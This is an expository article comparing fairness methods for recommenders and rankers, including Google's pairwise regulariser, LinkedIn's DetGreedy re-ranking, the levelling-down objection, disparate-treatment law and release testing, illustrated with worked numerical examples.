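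### How researchers judge these metrics now

Researchers have not agreed on the best measure of recommender fairness. In a thesis, Rampisela finds no clear standard for judging these measures and says that people often adopt them without analysing their limits. The same systems can look almost perfectly fair on one measure and very unfair on another, even when both range from 0 to 1. The thesis does not test pairwise measures because it excludes fairness between groups of items, which Rampisela considers already well studied.

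The gap in pairwise accuracy does well on some criteria, since its range is known and a gap of five points is easy to interpret. However, it cannot be computed if one group has no clicked items.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still measures accuracy by group, for rankings built from people's comparisons of candidates. It examines two separate sources of bias: the choice of which candidates to compare, and the methods used to compare and rank them. The task differs from recommendation, but choosing which candidates to compare corresponds to the retrieval step, which the pairwise metric does not evaluate.

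## How the gap is closed and who bears the cost

A ranker can reach equal accuracy by getting better at ranking one group's items or worse at ranking the other's. The pairwise regulariser gives both outcomes the same value, so the gap can shrink without anyone benefiting.

### Raising one group or lowering the other

This example uses ten inter-group pairs with invented margins. The user clicked an item from a small subgroup in five pairs and an item from outside that subgroup in the other five.

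| Clicked item | Margins | Average margin | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other | 0.35, 0.25, 0.15, 0.05, −0.05 | 0.15 | 80% |
| Subgroup | 0.25, 0.15, 0.05, −0.05, −0.15 | 0.05 | 60% |

Adding 0.1 to each of the subgroup's margins reduces the penalty from 0.33 to zero and brings both groups to 80% accuracy. Subtracting 0.1 from each of the other items' margins also reduces it to zero, but brings both groups to 60% accuracy, so some users are worse off and none are better off. The MMD penalty is also the same in both cases, because the two groups end up with identical margins each time.

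Only the ordinary training loss favours 80% over 60%, and 80% is harder to reach. To raise only the subgroup's margins, the ranker has to learn which subgroup items a user wants, and its features may not contain that information. Boosting every subgroup score by the same amount doesn't require that information, but as in the earlier four-pair example, it lowers the margins of pairs in which the user clicked an item outside the subgroup by as much as it raises the subgroup's.

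### Who gained and lost in Google's systems

Beutel and colleagues report that the subgroup's accuracy over all pairs visibly improved in the recommender, while inter-group accuracy fell for other items. If the subgroup is as rare among candidates as among all items, nearly all its comparisons are with items outside it, so its inter-group accuracy must have risen too.

To find out how the regulariser closed the gap, the researchers compared two rates on inter-group pairs. The first is how often users clicked the subgroup item. The second, which they call exposure, is how often the ranker placed that item above the other one, regardless of which the user clicked. In the production ranker, the two rates roughly matched. With the regulariser, exposure was well above the click rate, even at lower levels of engagement. The researchers conclude that the ranker shows subgroup items "at a higher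 rate than is natural" so that the users who want them will see them.

Some of this extra exposure is unavoidable. Let q be the share of inter-group pairs in which the user clicks the subgroup item, and let a be the accuracy, now equal for both groups. The ranker places the subgroup item first when it is right about a subgroup click or wrong about another click, so

exposure = qa + (1 − q)(1 − a) = q + (1 − a)(1 − 2q).

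If users click the subgroup item less than half the time and the ranker makes any mistakes, the last term is positive. A ranker trained under constraints that equalised the same accuracies would also have to show the subgroup item at a rate above its click rate.

An invented example with 300 inter-group pairs shows who pays:

| | Exposure matches clicks | Accuracy is equal |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the user clicks the subgroup item (100 pairs) | 60 | 72 |
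| Correct when the user clicks the other item (200 pairs) | 160 | 144 |
| Subgroup item ranked first | 100 | 128 |

Before the change, the ranker places the subgroup item first in 100 pairs, the same number in which users click it. It makes 40 mistakes against each group, which is 40% of the pairs where users click the subgroup item but only 20% of the pairs where they click the other item. Equalising the accuracies corrects 12 mistakes against the subgroup and adds 16 against other items.

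More users lose than gain in this example, but the loss is spread over a much larger group. If only 0.2% of candidates belong to the subgroup, an item outside it is rarely paired with one inside it. A fall in accuracy from 80% to 72% on those pairs lowers the other items' overall accuracy by about 0.016 percentage points, while the subgroup's overall accuracy rises by nearly 12 points.

The policy classifier is a less favourable example, because Beutel and colleagues reduced Group 2's ratio from 1.37 to 1.11 without lowering the group's own false positive rate. If that rate stayed at 10%, the rate for everyone else rose from 7.3% to 9.0%, or 171 more wrongful flags per 10,000 policy-abiding examples. In that case, Group 2's users were treated no better than before, though the classifier may have caught more violations.

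### Why calibration is not enough

A click model is calibrated if its predictions match observed frequencies. For example, users click 6% of the items that it gives a 6% chance of being clicked. Calibration is a common standard for recommenders, and some researchers have proposed it as a fairness criterion. Lemma 1 of the recommender paper states that calibration does not guarantee pairwise fairness.

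The proof is an example. Suppose users click 10% of group A's items and 6% of group B's, and the model predicts these averages for every item. It is calibrated for each group, but it ranks every A item above every B item. Inter-group accuracy is therefore 100% when the user clicks an A item and 0% when they click a B item. Within each group all scores tie, so breaking ties at random gives 50% accuracy. Overall accuracy is above 50% for A and below 50% for B, as long as some pairs are inter-group. A second lemma uses the same model to show that equal squared error is not enough either. If the average click rates were 70% and 30%, the mean squared error would be 0.21 for both groups.

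A perfect predictor is both calibrated and pairwise fair, so the lemma does not show that the two properties conflict. Beutel and colleagues still see a general tension between them, and read the extra exposure as a sign of it. They call the result "a reasonable trade-off" for now and hope that more accurate models will ease the tension. The exposure formula supports that hope, since with q at one third, the subgroup's extra exposure falls from 9.3 percentage points at 72% accuracy to 3.3 points at 90%.

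### The objection to levelling down

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, object to achieving equality by making people worse off. They count a better-served group's loss as levelling down only if the loss is not needed to help anyone else.

Their main example is a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the system finds 70% of future cancers in Black patients and 90% in white patients. Its operators first reclassify some uncertain Black patients as high-risk. The system then finds 80% of cancers in Black patients but also causes more unnecessary scans, and the operators decide they cannot accept any more false alarms. They could still close the gap by reclassifying some white patients as low-risk until the system finds only 80% of their cancers.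 That would satisfy equality of opportunity, but the system would miss ten more of every hundred cancers in white patients without finding any more in Black patients.

Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that the usual way of choosing models encourages this. A rule that two rates must match does not set their level, so developers pick the most accurate model that satisfies it. Accuracy falls least when the decisions changed are those made with the least confidence, and both groups have some of these. Changing a few in each group therefore reduces accuracy less than raising the worse-served group all the way, which would mean overturning decisions made with more confidence.

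Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In the results they show, the gap closed partly because the better-performing group's rate fell. They acknowledge that this does not prove the losses were avoidable. They also criticise reporting only the difference between groups, because it hides who gained and who lost. Google's published ratios have the same weakness. They cite a 2022 study of computer vision by Zietlow and others in which most fairness methods narrowed the gap while lowering the average true positive rate of every group.

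Moral philosophers have long debated this question. A strict egalitarian holds that equality is good in itself, so if some people had been unfairly denied public housing, abolishing it would be an improvement in one respect. Most egalitarians also care about welfare. Prioritarians, who give extra weight to benefits for the worse off, and sufficientarians, who want everyone to have enough, avoid the problem altogether.

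Mittelstadt and colleagues allow some exceptions. Levelling down can be justified where a group has an entrenched hold on a scarce resource, as men's teams have on college sports budgets. It can also serve as protest, as when Benton County, Oregon, suspended all marriage licences while the state's courts considered whether same-sex couples could marry. But Mittelstadt and colleagues reject it for cancer detection, where finding one patient's tumour takes nothing from another patient.

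Rankings are a mixed case. Places on a page are scarce, since an item can move up only if another moves down, but a better model could correctly rank the items users want from both groups, so accuracy is not scarce in the same way. If a boost helps users find subgroup items by pushing other items down, the loss is part of how the boost works, so it isn't levelling down in the narrow sense. The recommender's result appears to be mostly of this kind, while Group 2's looks much more like levelling down.

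### Lost shortcuts and minimum standards

One reply to the objection is that the other items lost only the accuracy they had gained through a shortcut. Beutel and colleagues take this loss as a sign that the ranker had stopped exploiting the difference between the groups. Lemma 1 gives the extreme case of the shortcut, where group A has 100% accuracy although the model has no information about any user's taste.

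This reply weakens the complaint that the ranker became worse at predicting what users want. But someone who wanted an item from outside the subgroup and now finds a subgroup item above it is still worse off, even if the old order was right for a crude reason.

Another approach is to maximise the accuracy of the worst-off group instead of aiming for equality. Suppose a team can choose among three rankers whose accuracies for the two groups are 80% and 60%, 60% and 60%, or 76% and 70%. Minimising the gap would lead the team to choose 60% and 60%, whereas maximising the lower accuracy would lead it to choose 76% and 70%, which gives the worse-served group ten more percentage points. *Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression* uses a robust method that maximises the lower accuracy. However, this method does not limit the remaining gap, and if one group's items are hard to tell apart, training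 may greatly reduce accuracy elsewhere for a small gain in that group.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rate constraints, which require every group's rate to reach a stated level. Lowering the better-served group's rate does not help meet this requirement. On the Adult census data, they raised the share of women with a positive prediction until it matched the men's share, which stayed the same. Levelling up in this way usually reduced overall accuracy more than standard methods did for the same degree of equality. They report these results on the training data because the test results were noisier.

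The method would be hard to use in Google's recommender because it adjusts each group's decisions by a separate amount, which requires knowing the group when making a decision. Raising the share of positive predictions is also easier than raising inter-group accuracy, since a classifier can accept everyone, while only one item of a pair can be ranked first.

### Networks that learn the group

A model can also treat groups differently without receiving group membership as an input. Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, looked for this in networks trained for demographic parity. They used nine attributes, such as smiling, young and male, from a dataset of celebrity photographs. For each of the 72 ordered pairs, and with each of twelve penalty weights, they trained networks to predict one attribute while penalising differences in the rate of positive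 predictions between groups defined by the other, protected attribute.

They then froze each network and trained a simple linear classifier to recover the protected attribute from its last internal layer. In 71 of the 72 cases, the classifier tended to become more accurate as the penalty weight increased, and in 62 the trend was statistically significant. When the network's task was to predict whether a person had been labelled attractive, the penalty raised the classifier's accuracy in recovering the person's sex by more than eight percentage points, to 98%.

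To see whether the networks used this information, Lohaus and colleagues built one that did so openly. It has two outputs: f, which predicts the main label, and g, which predicts the protected attribute. They combine these into a single score,

F = f + a₁g + a₂,

and choose the constants a₁ and a₂ to equalise the rates. Suppose g is 1 for women and 0 for men, a₁ is 0.6, a₂ is zero, and the system accepts anyone with a score above zero. A woman and a man who both have f = −0.4 would score 0.2 and −0.4, so the system would accept her and reject him. In effect, it has a cutoff of −0.6 for women and 0 for men.

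The researchers then chose the constants so that F copied the decisions of a network trained with the penalty. On the attractiveness task, the copy agreed with that network about as often as a retrained network with a different random seed did. Next, they replaced each person's g with the typical value for the other sex. For the fairest networks, up to 30% of decisions changed, compared with roughly 7% when the researchers changed only the seed. On the smiling task, where the penalty reduced the gap only from 15 to 10 percentage points, few decisions changed.

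The results for the attractiveness task are strong, but they cover photographs, in which sex is easy to detect. The copy is also imperfect, so the method can show that a network probably treats some people differently because of their sex, but cannot prove this for a particular person.

### The argument about disparate treatment

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, from disparate impact, which is when a neutral practice harms one group disproportionately. A 1991 amendment to Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment, prohibits setting different cutoff scores by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, even as affirmative action.

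Lohaus and colleagues argue that some fair networks break this kind of rule. They say inferring someone's sex does not avoid liability, because courts have accepted that a proxy can stand in for a protected characteristic. In *Hunt v. Cromartie*, the plaintiffs argued that officials had used location as a proxy for race. The two-output network openly changes people's scores according to their inferred group. Courts also accept evidence that similar people were systematically treated differently, so a network that makes nearly the same decisions as the two-output network should face the same test.

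A defendant could reply that two people with the same f are not really similar, because f came from biased data. Legal scholars also disagree about the legal risk of building fairness into a system. Kroll and colleagues consider including it in the original design the safest course. Bent argues that using race in training together with a fairness constraint already shows an intent to treat races differently. Lohaus and colleagues take a middle position, that the risk depends on the system and its data. Their argument covers education, employment and housing, so it is more relevant to a site that ranks job applicants than to one that ranks videos.

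### Does this extend to pairwise accuracy?

There is good reason to think Google's ranker could close the gap by adding a fixed boost to every subgroup item's score, which is the same operation as adding a₁g to f. The ranker had no group labels in service, so it would have to infer the group from an item's other features. The extra exposure of subgroup items is consistent with such a boost but does not prove that the ranker used one.

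But demographic parity can rule out even a perfect predictor, whereas a perfect ranker already has equal pairwise accuracy and needs no information about groups to achieve it. Lohaus and colleagues themselves think many criteria based on equal error rates need not involve disparate treatment.

The penalty could even make a ranker use group information less. In the example for Lemma 1, the model's only information is the difference between the groups' click rates. Giving every item the same score would discard that information and make accuracy 50% for both groups. A team could check this in its own ranker by training it with and without the regulariser and comparing how well a linear classifier recovers the group from the last layer.

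Google's earlier adversarial training penalised group information in the last layer, where Lohaus and colleagues found such information. They do not expect their results to hold for methods that remove it. Google's team adopted the correlation penalty for its stability, but that penalty is calculated only from the final scores, so the team lost a direct check on what the network had learned about groups.

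### US law in 2026

The Trump administration opposes disparate-impact rules, and its efforts against them include a 2025 executive order, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). In April 2026, the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. According to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*, the government argued that preventing unequal outcomes effectively requires developers to use characteristics such as race and sex when building models. A fairness penalty fits this description well because it needs group labels in training. The government's argument also resembles Bent's. Colorado had repealed the law by July, as Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

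In June, the Justice Department issued an opinion that the disparate-impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to discriminate by race. The EEOC withdrew two nearly 40-year-old documents on June 30, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). It has since asked the White House to review a proposal to rescind the guidelines, as Law360 reports in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The Education Department has made a similar change and will treat only intentional discrimination as a violation, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

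None of this has repealed the statute. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out that the June opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor legislation. Private and state-law claims also remain possible, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). Burrows, a former EEOC chair, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the Civil Rights Act's disparate-impact provisions still protect workers from unfair AI screening.

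An employer that ranks applicants therefore faces legal risk whether or not it corrects a gap. A rejected applicant may sue over disparate impact if the employer leaves the gap, and someone may claim disparate treatment if it trains with a penalty. Minimum rate constraints avoid needless losses, but the version Mittelstadt and colleagues tested adjusts decisions separately for each group, which comes closest to the different cutoffs that Title VII forbids. Bloomberg Government reports that the opinion also complicates employers' choice of whether to keep testing for unintentional bias.

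## Why product teams choose the penalty

Google's researchers give practical reasons for using a penalty that they cannot prove correct. The penalty works when most group labels are missing, requires little change to the existing model, and generally did not change business results in live tests. LinkedIn, which had gender data for the people it ranked, chose a re-ranking method that comes with a proof.

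### Published uses of the penalty

Almost all public evidence of adoption comes from Google, specifically the classifiers and recommenders in its 2019 papers and the content classifiers it had improved by November 2020.

Of these systems, only the recommenders used pairs. Prost and colleagues appear to have published the latest live results for the pairwise version in October 2019. No public account from 2025 or 2026 seems to show a service using it, although companies need not disclose individual terms in their training loss.

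Google also released the MMD penalty in a free software library, TensorFlow Model Remediation. According to TensorFlow's overview, the penalty should in theory work with any kind of input or model because it acts only on the output. The overview covers models that predict labels, so a team using the pairwise version would probably have to compute the margins itself. The library makes the method easy to obtain, but its existence is not evidence that anyone uses it.

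### Missing group labels

Some fairness methods are applied when a system makes a decision. Hardt and colleagues' adjustment, for example, sets a different threshold for each group, so the system must know each person's group when it makes a decision about them. Prost and Beutel explain that Google often can't know this, for reasons that include privacy policies. Users may also decline to share their demographic details or later delete them.

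A penalty needs group labels only during training, and only for some items. If 5% of items have a label, the ranker can learn from pairs of those items and then score the other 95% without knowing their groups. A re-ranking rule could not work with so few labels, because it could not count how many places each group had received.

LinkedIn has the same problem with race. Only about 6% of its US members have reported their race or ethnicity, according to *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, an independent audit by Behzad, Devic and colleagues. The company therefore estimates the probabilities of members' race or ethnicity from surnames, locations and survey answers. It encrypts and combines these estimates, then discards them. LinkedIn can measure a racial gap this way, but it deliberately designed the process to prevent any other use of the estimates, including re-ranking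 people by race.

### One model and an ordinary training run

In the classifier paper, Beutel and colleagues call simplicity and maintainability core requirements. In the recommender paper, Beutel and colleagues note that most production recommenders score items one at a time, and say they wanted a method that did not require throwing out existing techniques.

A penalty meets these requirements because it only adds a term to the loss. In TensorFlow's sample code, a developer gives a wrapper the existing model, a type of penalty and a weight, then trains the wrapped model as usual. Even Ramirez and colleagues, who argue against fixed penalties, accept that they are convenient. Standard training software still works, there are no extra variables to update, and each step takes about as much computation as before.

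But the penalty also creates work outside the model. In the sample code, its weight is a setting to tune, and the pairwise version needs a continuing supply of pairs from a randomised experiment. Beutel and colleagues describe these experiments as easy to run, but a service without one would have to build it and show some users random candidates.

The alternatives in 2019 also had drawbacks. Adversarial training was unstable, and the guarantee for constrained training covers a random mixture of models, which is awkward to serve. Google's researchers knew about constrained training, since the recommender paper cites work on it and thanks Andrew Cotter, who helped develop the method, for his comments. But they don't explain why they preferred a penalty to it. In the classifier paper, they write only that earlier methods "generally come with notable engineering concerns".

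Constrained training is now easier to adopt. Ramirez and colleagues point to two libraries that support it, Cooper and TensorFlow Constrained Optimization, and to a project that applied constraints to 100 subgroups at once. A team can also serve a single constrained model instead of a mixture. It would lose the theorem's guarantee and rely on measurement, as a team using a penalty does, but it would still have a stated limit. The remaining difficulty is reliability, because deep networks may need damped updates that engineers must tune for each problem.

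### Neutral business results

A fairness method also has to pass the tests that a company applies to any other product change. In live tests of Google's recommenders, the penalties had mostly neutral effects. Prost and Beutel point out that a less accurate classifier for removing toxic comments could let more of them through.

Research on related methods suggests how much these tests matter. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) reviews studies of biases that can grow as a recommender retrains on users' responses to its own recommendations. Of those studies, 54% measured only performance, 17% measured only fairness, and 29% measured both. Live tests and industry studies were the most likely to use performance measures, such as the share of recommendations users click.

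When a product team decides whether to launch a change based on performance, it will reject a method that loses clicks, even if the method is provably fair. A penalty is easier to launch because the team can lower its weight until the ranking no longer loses clicks.

### Re-ranking at LinkedIn

*Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes a method that LinkedIn used for all its recruiter customers. A recruiter enters search criteria, and LinkedIn ranks the members who match by the predicted likelihood of a successful hire. A final step reorders the list by gender.

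Each gender's target is its share of all the members who match the search. If that share is p, the first k results must include at least p × k people of that gender, rounded down. The rule applies at every k, so ranking all the women at the bottom would violate it.

LinkedIn's algorithm, DetGreedy, fills the list from the top. At each position, it does the following:

1. If any group is about to fall below its minimum, it chooses the highest-scoring remaining person from the groups in that position.
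2. Otherwise, it chooses the highest-scoring remaining person from any group that has not reached its maximum, which is p × k rounded up.

Suppose 60% of matching members are women and 40% are men, and every man scores higher than every woman. The first place goes to a man. The first two places must include at least one woman (0.6 × 2 = 1.2, rounded down), so the second goes to a woman. The third goes to a man, and the next two go to women. The first five results include three women and two men, which matches the target exactly.

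Geyik and colleagues prove that DetGreedy always meets the minimums for up to three groups, provided enough candidates are available. With four or more groups, it can fail. For example, suppose the targets are 40% for group A, 10% for B, and 25% each for C and D, and the highest scores are in A and B. DetGreedy fills the first three places with A, B and A. The first four places must include one person from C and one from D, but only one place is left.

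A more complex algorithm, DetConstSort, avoids this by looking ahead and revising earlier choices. Geyik and colleagues prove that it meets the minimums for any number of groups. LinkedIn still used DetGreedy, because it was simpler and gender fell within the three-group limit. In simulations of a million ranking tasks for each number of groups from two to ten, DetGreedy also kept the highest-scoring people nearer the top than the other fair algorithms did.

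For three weeks in 2018, LinkedIn tested DetGreedy on hundreds of thousands of recruiters, half of whom saw the re-ranked results.

| Measure | Original ranking | Re-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that met the minimum at every position | 33% | 95% |
| Average skew of the worse-represented gender, top 100 | −0.259 | −0.011 |

Skew is the natural logarithm of a group's share of the top results divided by its target share. A skew of −0.259 means the group had about 23% fewer places than its target, and −0.011 means about 1% fewer. (The paper gives −0.3 as the skew of a group with half its target share, but that is the base-10 logarithm. The natural logarithm is −0.69.) Neither the number of messages recruiters sent nor the number candidates accepted changed significantly.

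If the theorem's conditions had held in every search, the figure would have been 100%, not 95%. Geyik and colleagues do not explain the remaining 5%. LinkedIn ranks candidates in several passes, and one possible reason is that an early pass removed people needed for the final step.

LinkedIn's team also cites ease of use for its choice of re-ranking, which is nearly the opposite of Google's method. Re-ranking works with any model, and a separate service can do it without changes to training. It can also run after business rules, such as one that removes people who already work at the recruiter's company. Geyik and colleagues found re-ranking easier than removing bias during training. The two teams probably disagree because their data differ. Re-ranking is easy only if the system knows each person's group when it builds the list.

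The two methods also address different kinds of fairness. LinkedIn's rule controls how many women appear in the results, but not whether they are the women best suited to the job. A ranker could identify suitable men well and suitable women poorly, and the list would still comply. Re-ranking could not guarantee equal pairwise accuracy the way it guarantees representation, because pairwise accuracy depends on what the user clicks after seeing the list.

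### Other guarantees for finished lists

A guarantee about each list is useful only if some list can satisfy it. In 2018, Singh and Joachims proposed a method that reorders a finished model's results by solving a separate optimisation problem for each query, making the results as useful as possible while meeting a fairness constraint. *Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression* compared this method with others and reported that the problem had no solution for most queries in the expert search task. The method also failed on the business matching data, which Narasimhan and colleagues attribute to the small number of pairs per query.

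Short lists can make exposure constraints impossible to satisfy. Suppose a rule requires exposure in proportion to relevance, and a query returns two results, one from each group, with relevance 0.9 and 0.1. The more relevant result must then get nine times as much exposure as the other. But if the first position gets twice as much attention as the second, no ordering or mixture of orderings can give one result more than twice the exposure of the other.

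To get results for the expert search with Singh and Joachims's method, Narasimhan and colleagues relaxed its constraint separately for each query, in some cases by a lot. Pairwise accuracy fell to 0.37, from 0.53 with no fairness term, and the gap between women and men was still 0.85. The pairwise regulariser, which has no guarantee, reached an accuracy of 0.55 and a gap of 0.09. The comparison slightly favours the regulariser because Singh and Joachims's method does not aim at pairwise accuracy.

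Ferrara, Miyauchi and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Bubble Sort*, offer a stronger guarantee for attributes such as age that have no natural groups. They count the pairs in which the older person ranks lower and the pairs in which the older person ranks higher. The fairness score is

1 − |difference between the two counts| / number of pairs.

A score of 1 means that the two age orders are equally common. The aim is to reach a chosen score while reversing as few pairs from the original ranking as possible.

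Suppose five candidates are aged 25, 30, 40, 35 and 50, from first place to last. The older person ranks lower in nine of the ten pairs and higher in one, so the difference is 8 and the score is 0.2. To reach 0.6, the difference must fall to 4. Swapping two neighbours changes the order of only that pair, so each swap reduces the difference by at most 2, and at least two swaps are needed. The algorithm repeatedly swaps neighbours whose order adds to the imbalance, and it reaches the target in two swaps.

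Ferrara and colleagues prove that this is always optimal when every reversed pair counts equally. Their results are weaker when reversing people with very different scores counts for more. They prove that the weighted total of reversals approaches at most about 1.21 times the minimum in one special case, where the scores are whole numbers, the initial ranking runs from youngest to oldest, and the number of people is a power of two. Their experiments suggest that the total never exceeds twice the minimum in general, but they have not proved this.

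The algorithm needs the attribute of every person on the list, so it would not have suited Google's recommender. It also does not account for whether users want the items, and the version with the optimality proof can make any eligible swap. In the example, it could swap 35 with 50 and then 40 with 50. The ranking would meet the target, but the two youngest candidates would still be in the top two places. LinkedIn's rule is stricter in this respect because it applies to the top of the list as well as to the whole list.

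### Testing before release

A team can set a condition for release without a proof about training. It can measure the fairness gap on pairs not used in the penalty and launch the ranker only if the gap is clearly below a stated limit.

Suppose the limit is 3 percentage points and the measured gap is 1.8 points. If the margin of error is 4 points, the model should not pass, because the true gap could be as high as 5.8 points. With a margin of 1 point, the upper end of the range is 2.8 points, so the model can pass.

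This test guarantees that a model whose true gap is at or above the limit will pass no more than about 2.5% of the time. The guarantee has the same form as the inequality of Thomas and colleagues, but it applies to the decision to release a model rather than to the training, so it holds whether the training used a penalty, constraints or something else.

The test also requires independent pairs that represent the people who will use the system. Repeated attempts weaken it. If a team tests 20 models whose true gaps are exactly at the limit, each on new pairs, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. If the ranker keeps training after release, the result soon describes an old model.

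A live experiment can show what recorded pairs cannot, such as whether people use the service less. A live fairness test should report both the fairness gap and engagement. LinkedIn's test reported both. Google's recommender paper reports the gap for one model and engagement for a set of live experiments, so readers cannot match the gap to a specific engagement result.

### An outside audit

Outsiders still have to trust the company's internal tests. Behzad and colleagues checked LinkedIn's recruiter search without the company's help. Between December 2024 and May 2025, they ran 78 queries and collected rankings of about 26,000 people. They inferred gender mostly from first names, and their labels agreed with manual checks 95% of the time.

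In nearly all of the eight queries with the most complete data, women had a smaller share of the top places than of the results as a whole. The gap was largest in the first 25 places and had almost disappeared by the hundredth. Some of that narrowing was inevitable, because six of the eight queries returned fewer than 200 people and a group's share of a complete list always equals its share of the results.

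For 12 queries with almost complete results, the auditors found that the skew at 25, 50, 75 and 100 places was significantly worse than LinkedIn's published average of −0.011. The comparison at 25 places is harsh because LinkedIn's rule allows rounding. If women are 30% of the matching members, their target for 25 places is 7.5, but a compliant list may include only seven, which is a skew of −0.07. At 100 places, however, the audit used the same measure as LinkedIn's report, and the skew was still worse.

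When the auditors repeated searches over five days, they also found that women were about seven percentage points more likely than men to drop out of the top 25 or top 50. LinkedIn's theorem does not address this instability, because every one of those lists could have met the minimums.

None of this proves that DetGreedy failed. LinkedIn may have changed its system since 2019, and because the full version of the product was practically unavailable to the auditors, they used a cheaper one that shows only people within three steps of the user's network. But recruiters see the current system's results, and nobody could have found these gaps from a 2019 theorem.

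Auditors can check representation by looking at the page, but they can't see pairwise accuracy there. To let them check it, a company that uses the pairwise regulariser would have to give them its data or let them run their own randomised experiment.

The law gives little guidance on what evidence is enough. Behzad and colleagues note that it is uncertain how US hiring law applies to digital recruitment, and refer to *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit still in progress when they wrote. An employer can check its compliance with the 80% rule by measuring outcomes, without a theorem about its software. The planned withdrawal of the federal disparate-impact guidelines would leave employers with less official guidance on such measurements.

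### Requirements that weaken unnoticed

The ease of adjusting a penalty weight is also why Ramirez and colleagues object to penalties on accountability grounds. Suppose a company decides that a classifier must have no fairness gap. An engineer lowers the penalty weight to recover some accuracy, a small gap returns, and the team reports only the accuracy.

The objection applies to Google's published work, since neither of the 2019 papers gives a maximum acceptable gap. The recommender's inter-group advantage for other items fell to 2.6%, which Beutel and colleagues regard as effectively closing the gap. But readers cannot tell whether 5% would also have counted as success, or whether a later model with a 10% gap would have stayed in use.

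A release limit addresses much of the objection, because the model will fail the test if the team lowers the penalty weight too far. The limit must be written down before the test, and someone other than the engineers who tune the model should have to approve any change to it. Otherwise the team can loosen the limit without anyone else noticing, just as it can lower the weight.

Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty may be the better choice when fairness is a preference to balance against other aims, but they object to using one for a non-negotiable requirement. Google described the recommender result as "a reasonable trade-off", which suggests that its researchers were treating fairness as something to balance. A company that publicly presents equal accuracy as a firm commitment would have a harder time defending a penalty with no stated limit.

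Defenders of the penalty can reply that a team may also miss a failure because it trusts a theorem. Constrained training met its stated limit on test data in only three of the seven comparisons by Narasimhan and colleagues. LinkedIn's algorithm had a proof that covered the number of groups it used, but 5% of searches still broke the rule. Measurement revealed both problems. A team that relied on the theorem and stopped checking would have been worse off than one that monitored an unproven penalty.

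That reply works only if the monitoring is good enough, which is hard for a subgroup as small as the one in Google's recommender. A team that cannot collect millions of clicked pairs could allow a larger margin of error, but it would then have to reject some fair models.
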